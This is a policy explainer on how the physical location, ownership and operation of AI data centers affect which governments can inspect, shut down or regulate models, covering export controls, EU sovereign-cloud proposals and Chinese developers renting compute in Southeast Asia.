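# Where AI Models Run: How the Location of Computing Affects Oversight, Shutdown and Security

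## What "where a model runs" means

Large AI models run on compute, meaning specialized chips and the machinery that powers, cools and connects them. Data centers hold thousands of these chips in industrial buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Each data center is subject to the laws of the country it is in, depends on that country's power grid and is within reach of its police. Its location affects who can inspect a model, order a shutdown, investigate an accident or steal the model. It is hard to say how much, because people use "location" to mean several different things.

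Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, rents compute through a chain of companies in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL group data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centers in the region and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and found about US$13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Many of these deals are with Alibaba's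 Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which has agreements for capacity through 2028. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries also have cloud contracts with each other worth about US$300 million.

Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad send their jobs to the machines over the internet. People in the industry told the business magazine 财经 (Caijing), in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, that many have settled on training abroad and serving at home. Training produces a model, and serving, or inference, is running the finished model to answer requests. Engineers in China could train a model on machines in Malaysia leased from a Singapore company, then serve it from China and any other country where the developer has servers. Alibaba's cloud business opened two data centers of its own in Johor, Malaysia, in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*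 (2026).

### The facts that "location" covers

Saying that such a model "runs in Malaysia" gives only one of the eight facts listed in the table, which also shows what depends on each. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it.

| Fact | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Site of the chips | Which state's police can enter, whose grid supplies the power, which wars and storms are near |
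| Site of each copy of the weights | Where a thief could take the model, and where it could go on running after a shutdown elsewhere |
| Owner of the chips | Who may sell, move or mortgage the machines |
| Operator, and its home state | Who can cut a customer off, and which foreign government can give that company orders |
| Tenant (the customer renting the compute) | Who chooses what the chips work on |
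| Administrators | Who can start, stop and copy things in practice, and from which country |
| Users | Whom a failure harms, and which further states may claim a say |
| Place of the logs | Where an investigator has to look for records |

The host state is the country where the data center stands. A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters, and one project can involve companies with different home states. For example, Wang (2026) reported in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* that OpenAI, an American developer, has a multi-year agreement for dedicated capacity from Firmus, an Australian company, at two sites in Malaysia. Malaysia is the host state, Australia is the operator's home state, and the United States is the tenant's.

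Even "operator" can refer to two companies. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that about 60% of data centers belonged to the company whose hardware was inside. The other 40% were colocation sites, where one company runs the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Under either arrangement, the owner of the hardware may use it or rent it out as a cloud service. In the Johor case, YTL had the building and Speedmatrix ran the chips, so an order to switch off the power would have gone to YTL and an order to close Alibaba's account to Speedmatrix. Such splits are normal among frontier developers, most of which do not own the chips they use, according to the research group Epoch AI.

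Ownership can decide whether an arrangement is lawful. Grunewald notes that US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A new US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changed the legal position of some tenants without any chips being moved. It imposes license requirements aimed at Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centers, The Business Times reported.

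Administrators can start, stop, configure and monitor servers remotely, using software called a control plane. They can often do this from another country, which is a problem for governments that want AI under domestic control. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" packages that promise more local control over infrastructure and data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these often rearrange a country's dependencies.

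Logs are records of who signed in, which jobs ran and what went into and came out of a model. The operator's logs mostly concern machines and accounts, while the tenant's may contain the requests and answers. Either company can store its logs in a third country, so moving the chips does not necessarily move the logs.

### Why training and inference end up in different places

In training, the chips run huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for weeks or months. Thousands of chips have to combine their adjustments repeatedly, which is much easier when they are close together and connected by very fast links. Because no customer is waiting for any single step, the cluster can be far from a city, provided it has power.

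Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that a typical new data center drew about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large AI sites now often need gigawatts, and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Because power is scarce, places that can supply it quickly attract new data centers. In Johor, for example, contracted data center capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to a market estimate that Caijing cited in August 2026. That total covers all data centers, not only those used for AI.

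Inference is easier to divide. A request needs one copy of the weights, on one server or a small group of servers, and the copies do not have to communicate with each other. A developer can therefore put copies in many countries and send each user to a nearby one. According to Brookings, this makes responses faster and lowers bandwidth costs. The delay is partly physical, because light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 kilometers away takes at least a tenth of a second. That is noticeable in a voice conversation but hardly matters when a model works on a programming task for an hour, so such work can also go to distant sites.

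The weights are far easier to move than the chips. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit line could carry them to another continent in under 40 minutes. Once the copies have been sent, the training site doesn't need to keep one. Knowing where a model was trained therefore doesn't establish where its copies are now, and their locations may change within the hour.

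Access to chips also affects where models run, along with distance and power. According to Caijing, Chinese developers keep inference at home largely because it demands less of the chips, and go abroad for the training that needs the most computing power. Moonshot seems to have sought capacity abroad for both. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with that account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November Moonshot was in talks to lease 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Documents also describe a deal to rent 32 servers with restricted Nvidia chips inside China, though Moonshot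 disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot's general dependence on foreign sites is better supported than either the Thai claim or the Chinese documents. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute.

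### Which countries have the compute

Most AI compute is in the United States. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up there. About 10% had ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, put it at 78% of new compute for the first half of 2026. It also reported that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only a tenth of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

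Older figures measure other things. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip) and China had 15%. The American share is smaller when all kinds of computing are counted: *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 industry estimate of 54%.

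The distribution looks much more even in a count of cloud regions, the clusters of linked data centers from which cloud companies sell their services. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarizes a 2025 count by University of Oxford researchers, which covered nine American, Chinese and European providers. The researchers found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 with hardware suitable for training and nine with hardware suited only to inference. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

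The United States thus had a fifth of the regions but, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly three quarters of the compute. The gap arises mainly because the census counts each region once, whether it contains a few hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out clusters that their owners do not offer as a public cloud. It is therefore a poor guide to where the largest models come from, though it is a reasonable guide to where customers can rent AI chips, and so to which governments have at least some public AI compute on their territory.

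The 2025 census also can't be compared with its predecessor to show a trend. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted 101 regions with GPUs in 30 countries in October 2023, but it covered six providers rather than the later census's nine and left out custom chips such as Google's. It listed Argentina, Chile and Peru as well as Brazil. The first three are missing from the 2025 census, either because the providers had withdrawn old chips or because the researchers had changed what they counted. The earlier census does show that the best hardware was concentrated in a few places at the time. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the leading chip for training, and eight of them were in the United States.

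| What the figure counts | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of all kinds | 2025 | 54% | not given | Richardson and colleagues |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 2025 | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 | ITPro |
| Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

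China's share is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI has estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, so the median estimate is about 4% of the total.

None of these figures measures use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are open to remote customers. The difference between location and use is large for China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely together make up almost half of the AI compute available to it. Ownership also differs from location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,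 up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since some of those companies' chips are abroad and some of the chips on American soil belong to others.

### Changing only the site

Debates about building abroad often compare a domestic data center that has a well-known operator and strong security with a foreign one that has a lesser-known operator and weaker security. If the foreign site looks more dangerous, the country it is in may explain little of the difference. Brookings similarly says that the seriousness of the risks depends on whether an American cloud giant or a foreign company runs the facility, what work the facility does, and how closely the host country is aligned with the United States.

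A stricter comparison holds the rest constant. If only the site changed, with the same operator, developer and security design, what would change?

Suppose that OpenAI and Firmus moved their Malaysian capacity to Norway and kept the same chips, contracts, software and locks. Norwegian police, instead of Malaysian police, could then enter the building, and a Norwegian court could order the power off. The chips might need a new export license on different terms, users in Southeast Asia would wait slightly longer for answers, and the building would face different risks in a war. But the US government would have the same authority over OpenAI as before, and the Australian government would have the same authority over Firmus. The same people would hold the administrator accounts, and a hacker who stole one of their passwords would gain the same access as in Malaysia.

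Changing where a model runs usually changes other things too. Firmus would probably hire Norwegian technicians, and some host states require a local partner or local data storage. An export license may also require guards and inspections. These are effects of choosing a country, but they work through staff, contracts and security design, which a company or government can sometimes change without moving the chips.

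## Which governments can give orders to a data center

A government that orders a company to shut down a model or hand over records needs a legal basis for applying its law to that company and a way to penalize refusal. The location of the chips affects both, but other factors often matter as much.

### Legal grounds and the means to enforce them

Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. According to Richardson and colleagues, this is the usual basis for claims over data centers, and it gives the host state a claim over every site within its borders. It can also give France a claim when someone uses a model running in Malaysia to defraud people in Paris, because the fraud affects people in France.

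Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so an American cloud company remains subject to American law when it runs machines in Johor. Richardson and colleagues call such operators jurisdictional hooks, meaning legal bases for a state to claim authority over something otherwise outside its reach.

The protective principle covers a narrow class of acts by foreigners abroad that threaten a state's security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. A government might invoke it against foreigners who used a model overseas to attack its defense networks. It would be a weak basis for routinely regulating a foreign company's chips.

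These principles limit what a state may regulate, but the government still needs a domestic law that authorizes the particular order. US courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

Geography restricts enforcement much more than it restricts legal claims. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, which in practice usually means the other state must consent. Malaysian police can enter a data center in Johor, seize the servers and arrest people who obstruct them, while American or French police would need Malaysia's permission. Other governments have to put pressure on the company through what it has within their own borders, such as offices, bank accounts, executives and customers. A company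 with nothing in a country can often ignore a fine from that country's courts.

Even at home, a government may have authority over a system without controlling it. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) gives the example of India, which in February 2026 required large platforms to use automated tools against illegal material. The BBC later reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements leading to child sexual abuse material. The Indian government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content within a day of the report, but Meta still built and ran the screening tools.

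A government might also break into machines abroad over the internet, without asking the operator or the host state. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that states disagree about whether this is lawful. France and the African Union say that a state violates sovereignty whenever it accesses systems on another state's territory without authorization. Japan and most Western states judge such access by whether it causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that international law currently contains a sovereignty rule of this kind, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

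Secretly copying a model's weights would therefore be unlawful on the French view and probably lawful on the Japanese one, since the machines would keep working. Kurosaki argues that the law is moving toward the French view, partly because governments now treat weights as national security assets. Most of the evidence for this shift is official statements, and states that are good at hacking have a reason to resist it. The location of the servers matters a great deal here, whoever owns them, because the intruder would violate the sovereignty of the state that hosts them.

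### An American data center in Malaysia with a European tenant

Suppose an American cloud company has a Malaysian subsidiary that runs a data center in Johor. A French AI developer rents chips there and serves its model to users in Europe. Some of the cloud company's administrators work in Seattle, and the developer's engineers work in Paris. The table shows what each government could do, assuming its domestic law authorizes the order.

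| Government | Whom it can most easily command | What it might order | What it can do if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The subsidiary and its local staff | Open the building, hand over records, disconnect machines | Enter by force, seize servers, arrest staff, fine the subsidiary |
| United States | The parent company and any American staff | Hand over data the company controls, stop serving a customer under sanctions | Fine the parent, prosecute its executives, withhold export licenses |
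| France and the EU | The developer | Document the model, change it or take it off the European market | Search the Paris office, fine the developer, bar the model from sale |

The subsidiary is legally a Malaysian company, so the American government would have to send most orders to the parent, which would instruct the subsidiary. A few US sanctions programs, including the one on Iran, also cover the conduct of foreign subsidiaries. If managers in Johor refused, the parent could dismiss them, or its administrators in Seattle could close the customer's account themselves. Malaysia could forbid the local staff to help, but it would probably have to cut the site's outside connections to stop the administrators in Seattle.

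France has no power over the building, but it does have power over the developer's engineers, who know the model best and, working from Paris, can use their own accounts to stop a job or delete the weights. France might also put pressure on the American parent through the parent's European business, if French or EU law provided a ground.

Replacing one of the companies can change these powers more than moving the building. If a Malaysian company with no American business bought the data center, the US government would lose its power over the operator and would rely mainly on the conditions of the chips' export license. If a Chinese developer replaced the French one, the Chinese government would gain the influence over the tenant that the French government had.

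Malaysia hosts data centers of both Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Alibaba, which exposes infrastructure on its soil to American and Chinese law. Huynh suggests that the government may have accepted this overlap knowingly, because having both suppliers gives it an alternative if the United States or China threatens to cut off access.

### How much foreign compute has American operators

Large projects typically have an American operator, as in this example. Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity about each country, checked the results by hand and recorded who ran each site or sold cloud services from it. The list includes existing and planned projects and ends in the third quarter of 2024.

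Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used the reported investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
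| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were much larger than average. Their share was even higher among projects with a reported AI use.

From these figures, Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's compute the US government might claim authority over. They took the 54% of capacity estimated to be on American soil and added the American operators' 48% share of the remaining 46%:

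0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The result is 76%, or about 80% with the AI investment share in place of the overall one.

The calculation assumes that no American company ran any project without an identified operator. American companies had about 75% of the investment that did have an identified operator. If they had the same share of the rest, their total share would be about 88%, and if they ran all of it, about 93%.

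Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high. China publishes little about its data centers, so the list probably leaves out many sites with no American operator. The researchers also asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects", so the results may have favored announcements that involved governments. Investment pays for land, buildings and power as well as chips, and those costs vary between countries.

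The list is incomplete in places. The researchers found American and Chinese operators together in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia is missing, although AWS and Alibaba both operate there. The study is good evidence that American companies run a large part of the compute outside the United States, but the actual share could be quite different, especially after two more years of construction.

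It also measures potential legal claims, which are easier to establish than control. Richardson and colleagues note that control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. They expect the United States would probably have to negotiate with host states before using its operators to regulate AI abroad.

### Whether a state has to host compute to govern it

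Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that host states are better placed to govern AI through compute. Data centers are large and have a fixed location, which puts them under a state's territorial jurisdiction, the most enforceable kind. Every state has this jurisdiction, even those without important AI companies or a market that matters to developers. A host state could, for example, require an audit of the algorithms and data before a training run begins. A state that makes rules for machines abroad may have trouble enforcing them, and other states may object.

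The researchers used their 2023 census of cloud regions to sort countries by this kind of power. They called the United States, China and 15 other countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North". Thirteen countries in the "Compute South" had older chips, better suited to running finished models. Those countries could control which systems ran locally but had less influence over how developers made them. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips from the six cloud companies in the census.

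A host state has less power over developers if they can move their work to another country. If Malaysia required an audit before training, a developer could train the same model in Thailand or Norway, unless those countries had the same rule. A state that controls which models run in its data centers also has little control over which models its residents use, because developers can serve those residents from another country.

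A country's position can also change quickly. In October 2023 Malaysia was in the Compute South, with a single region that offered chips launched in 2017. By 2026 OpenAI had arranged dedicated capacity there, and Alibaba was using Nvidia chips in Johor.

The more serious objection is that the operator's home state may have as much power over a data center as the host state, because cloud companies must obey their home states' laws as well as local ones, and some of those laws apply abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge this but left the providers' nationality for later research. The Oxford group's later census of nine providers distinguishes which country the compute is in from the nationality of the data centers' owners and of the chip suppliers.

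A host state such as Malaysia can disconnect a data center on its own territory by force, without the company's cooperation. This power is most useful in an emergency at a known site. The operator's home state, such as the United States, needs the company to carry out its orders, but a single order can cover data centers in dozens of countries. The home state is therefore better placed to set rules for many sites at once. A host could do the same only by persuading other hosts to adopt its rules.

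### Laws that apply wherever the chips are

Some AI laws apply based on where a company sells its model or what kind of model it develops. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It applies to a model that an American company trained in Malaysia and runs in Norway, if the company offers it in the EU.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. Developers must prepare technical documentation and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint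 a representative inside it, so regulators have a local contact even if every chip is abroad.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) illustrates the EU's reach with a hypothetical American company that trains a model on a pirated website in Ukraine, and concludes that the company could not sell its service in the EU. This conclusion is too strong, because it rests on the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. However, the EU's AI Act does require anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a copyright policy. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained.

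Laws that depend on market access lose their force when a company can do without the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The EU's AI Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could train and test a model abroad for months before most of the Act's duties applied.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition does not depend on where the chips were. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

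New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Moving a training cluster from Texas to Malaysia would make little difference under the law, as long as the developer still did business in New York.

### When two governments give conflicting orders

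A company can usually obey several governments at once, but not when one orders something that another forbids. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, faced conflicting demands under US and European law in the 2000s. It kept a duplicate of its records at a center in the United States, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain some of them. In 2006, European data protection authorities found that SWIFT had violated European law by complying.

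SWIFT then reorganized its systems so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. The US government had to negotiate an agreement with the EU, concluded in 2010, to keep receiving the data. Moving the records worked because SWIFT was a Belgian company, and its American center had brought the records within easy reach of a US subpoena. An American company that moved its records would still have been subject to US orders. The CLOUD Act of 2018 now makes this explicit for data that American providers control abroad.

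If no agreement resolves the conflict, the company has to choose which law to break. It will probably consider where it has the most revenue, staff and equipment to lose. For an American cloud company with one data center in Malaysia, the US government can usually threaten more. But Malaysia could arrest the local manager the same day, while a US court case might take months.

### Whether a "sovereign cloud" removes foreign reach

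Cloud companies sell "sovereign" packages that promise local storage and sometimes local staff or a separate local company. Microsoft France, however, has an American parent company. In June 2025 it told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee protection from US authorities, even for data stored in France under a sovereign offering, according to the essay *Sovereign Compute*. Its representative added that no such data had been transferred to those authorities.

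The EU is now considering stronger rules. Three non-European companies have more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a legislative proposal published on June 3. The Commission worries that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over data, and that decisions made abroad could interrupt their services. The proposal would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to the public sector, using criteria set out in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

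| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU, with exceptions at the customer's request | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU as well | Yes, if safeguards prevent foreign access to data, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions |
| 3 | Staff must be EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved the company's home state |
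| 4 | The provider must keep effective control of its software, free of foreign control | No |

Almost every provider selling to public bodies would need level 1, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Governments would use risk assessments to decide which services need a higher level. The framework would not generally bind a private AI developer that rents chips for training, although the Commission could later require some companies in critical sectors to assess their cloud providers.

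Level 1 leaves American authority over an American parent company largely intact. Level 2 is harder to judge. A European rule can't cancel a US court order, so the provider would have to organize itself so that the parent could not carry out the order. For example, it might give the European subsidiary sole control of the administrator accounts and let customers hold their own encryption keys. It is uncertain whether this separation would withstand determined pressure from the parent's home state.

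Levels 3 and 4 deal directly with ownership. To approve a foreign company's home state for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the state cannot compel providers to disrupt services or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognize. The United States would struggle to meet that condition because its sanctions bind American companies abroad. The law firm William Fry similarly argues in Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* that a provider's ability to comply depends more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

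Even level 4 would leave Europe dependent on foreign chips, since the criteria cover software and exclude hardware. The European Commission used a separate scale to buy cloud services for EU institutions, and the top grade on that scale requires complete European control of technology and operations. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes this grade as "not today relevant" because of existing dependence on foreign chips and hardware. At the minimum grade for that purchase, a service could keep running after a break with its foreign technology supplier, but it might no longer receive updates or security patches. A government that could stop those updates would still have some influence over the service, even without access to the building or the data.

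The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Warso and Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it, in part because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk.

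Under the proposal, only the member state where a provider has its main establishment could enforce the framework, with powers to inspect premises, seize records and impose fines. If a French company's servers were in Finland, the French authority would be in charge. It could ask its Finnish counterpart for information, and Finland would normally have up to two months to respond.

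## Export licenses and the conditions they attach to a site

A country that supplies AI chips can influence foreign data centers by refusing to export the chips until the buyer accepts its terms, even when it is neither the host state nor the operator's home state. The United States has the most power to do this, because American companies design most of the leading chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but US export law also covers foreign-made chips produced with American technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia can need American permission.

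The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs this system. It controls exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, which include changes in who uses an item or for what purpose. US law therefore still applies to a chip after delivery, and a company in Johor that sold its chips to a neighboring company could need a BIS license.

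### What a license can require

An applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Individual licenses are confidential, but BIS has published the conditions for one class of sales, those to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 it began to consider these sales case by case, after years of presuming that it would refuse them.

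The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires export license applications to describe the receiving facility's physical security and how it screens customers. The facility must also limit who can rent the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave the United States. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

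Only physical security depends on the building. Customer screening and remote access depend on the operator's staff and software, and would work the same way in another country. The laboratory can confirm what the exporter shipped, but it can't tell BIS what happened to the chips afterward.

Under this policy, a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in China could get a case-by-case review, but BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the data center was in Malaysia.

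### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In 2023 it extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 it created a way for foreign data centers to become "validated end users". According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), approved centers could receive chips through a streamlined process if they met security conditions.

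That 2025 document, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have gone much further. BIS published it in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips to any user in any country, with exceptions that effectively sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom, could import chips with few restrictions.
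- Most other countries, including Malaysia and the UAE, each had a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, plus whatever approved data center companies brought in.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal.

The rule also barred an approved American cloud company from putting more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any single middle-tier country.

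The AI Diffusion Rule included the first US export control on model weights, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025). The control covered closed models, meaning those whose weights are kept private, if their training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that weights are valuable because they are much harder to reproduce than a model's design. It wanted developers to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security, and companies to build the largest training clusters only in low-risk countries. A data center's security would have helped determine which chips it could receive and which models it could hold.

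None of this took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the requirements, but BIS announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The baseline security duties for approved data centers were not due until January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The announcement left an older restriction in doubt. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a new worldwide license requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer enforcing. Exporters asked whether they could now sell without a license to, for example, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement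 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) said they could not. It also told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice".

### Licenses for G42 and Humain

The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under the 2023 rules. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. The chips were enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year.

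The department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. It also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before approving the sales. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42. Such delays frustrate buyers, but they give the supplier repeated chances to check that a buyer has kept its promises before sending more.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

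A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 removed the license requirement for some buyers in the UAE. Just Security described the result as near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42. It said state-backed companies such as G42 could now buy chips and host leading models without the security conditions on earlier shipments. It said limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers had also ended, because BIS had imposed them through licenses that no longer applied.

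The general US export regulations, in 15 C.F.R. 750.7(i), end a license's conditions once the goods could be shipped without a license, even if the goods have already been delivered. If BIS exempts a buyer from the license requirement, the conditions on chips already in that buyer's data center therefore also end, unless another rule or a contract preserves them.

The exemption is narrower than Just Security's description suggests. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that it covers only recipients named on a list, and that every end user of the chips must also be on that list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the defense ministry, but not state-owned corporations. It also includes two Emirati AI companies, one of which is evidently G42, and the local subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies. Any other company in the UAE still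 needs a license.

The approval for the two AI companies is temporary. It ends on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they "become US companies" by then, a phrase the rule doesn't define. Just Security says Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, the United States would be replacing authority over the chips with authority over their owner. This could be more durable because it would cover all of G42's data centers. But majority American ownership alone would not provide guards for the sites or give BIS information about who was renting the chips.

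Humain received its license at the same time as G42, with conditions described in the same way. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's conditions should still apply. Neither company moved its data center, so the difference comes from an American decision about who needs a license.

The practical effect in the UAE may also be smaller than the legal one. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had already built compliance programs to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and resale. They may keep these programs to reassure American developers, or because the two AI companies could need licenses again in April. But BIS would find it harder to penalize them if they relaxed their standards.

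### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

While BIS tightened its controls on chip sales, renting chips remained largely outside them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that a company supplying computing power over a network is not exporting the computers, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

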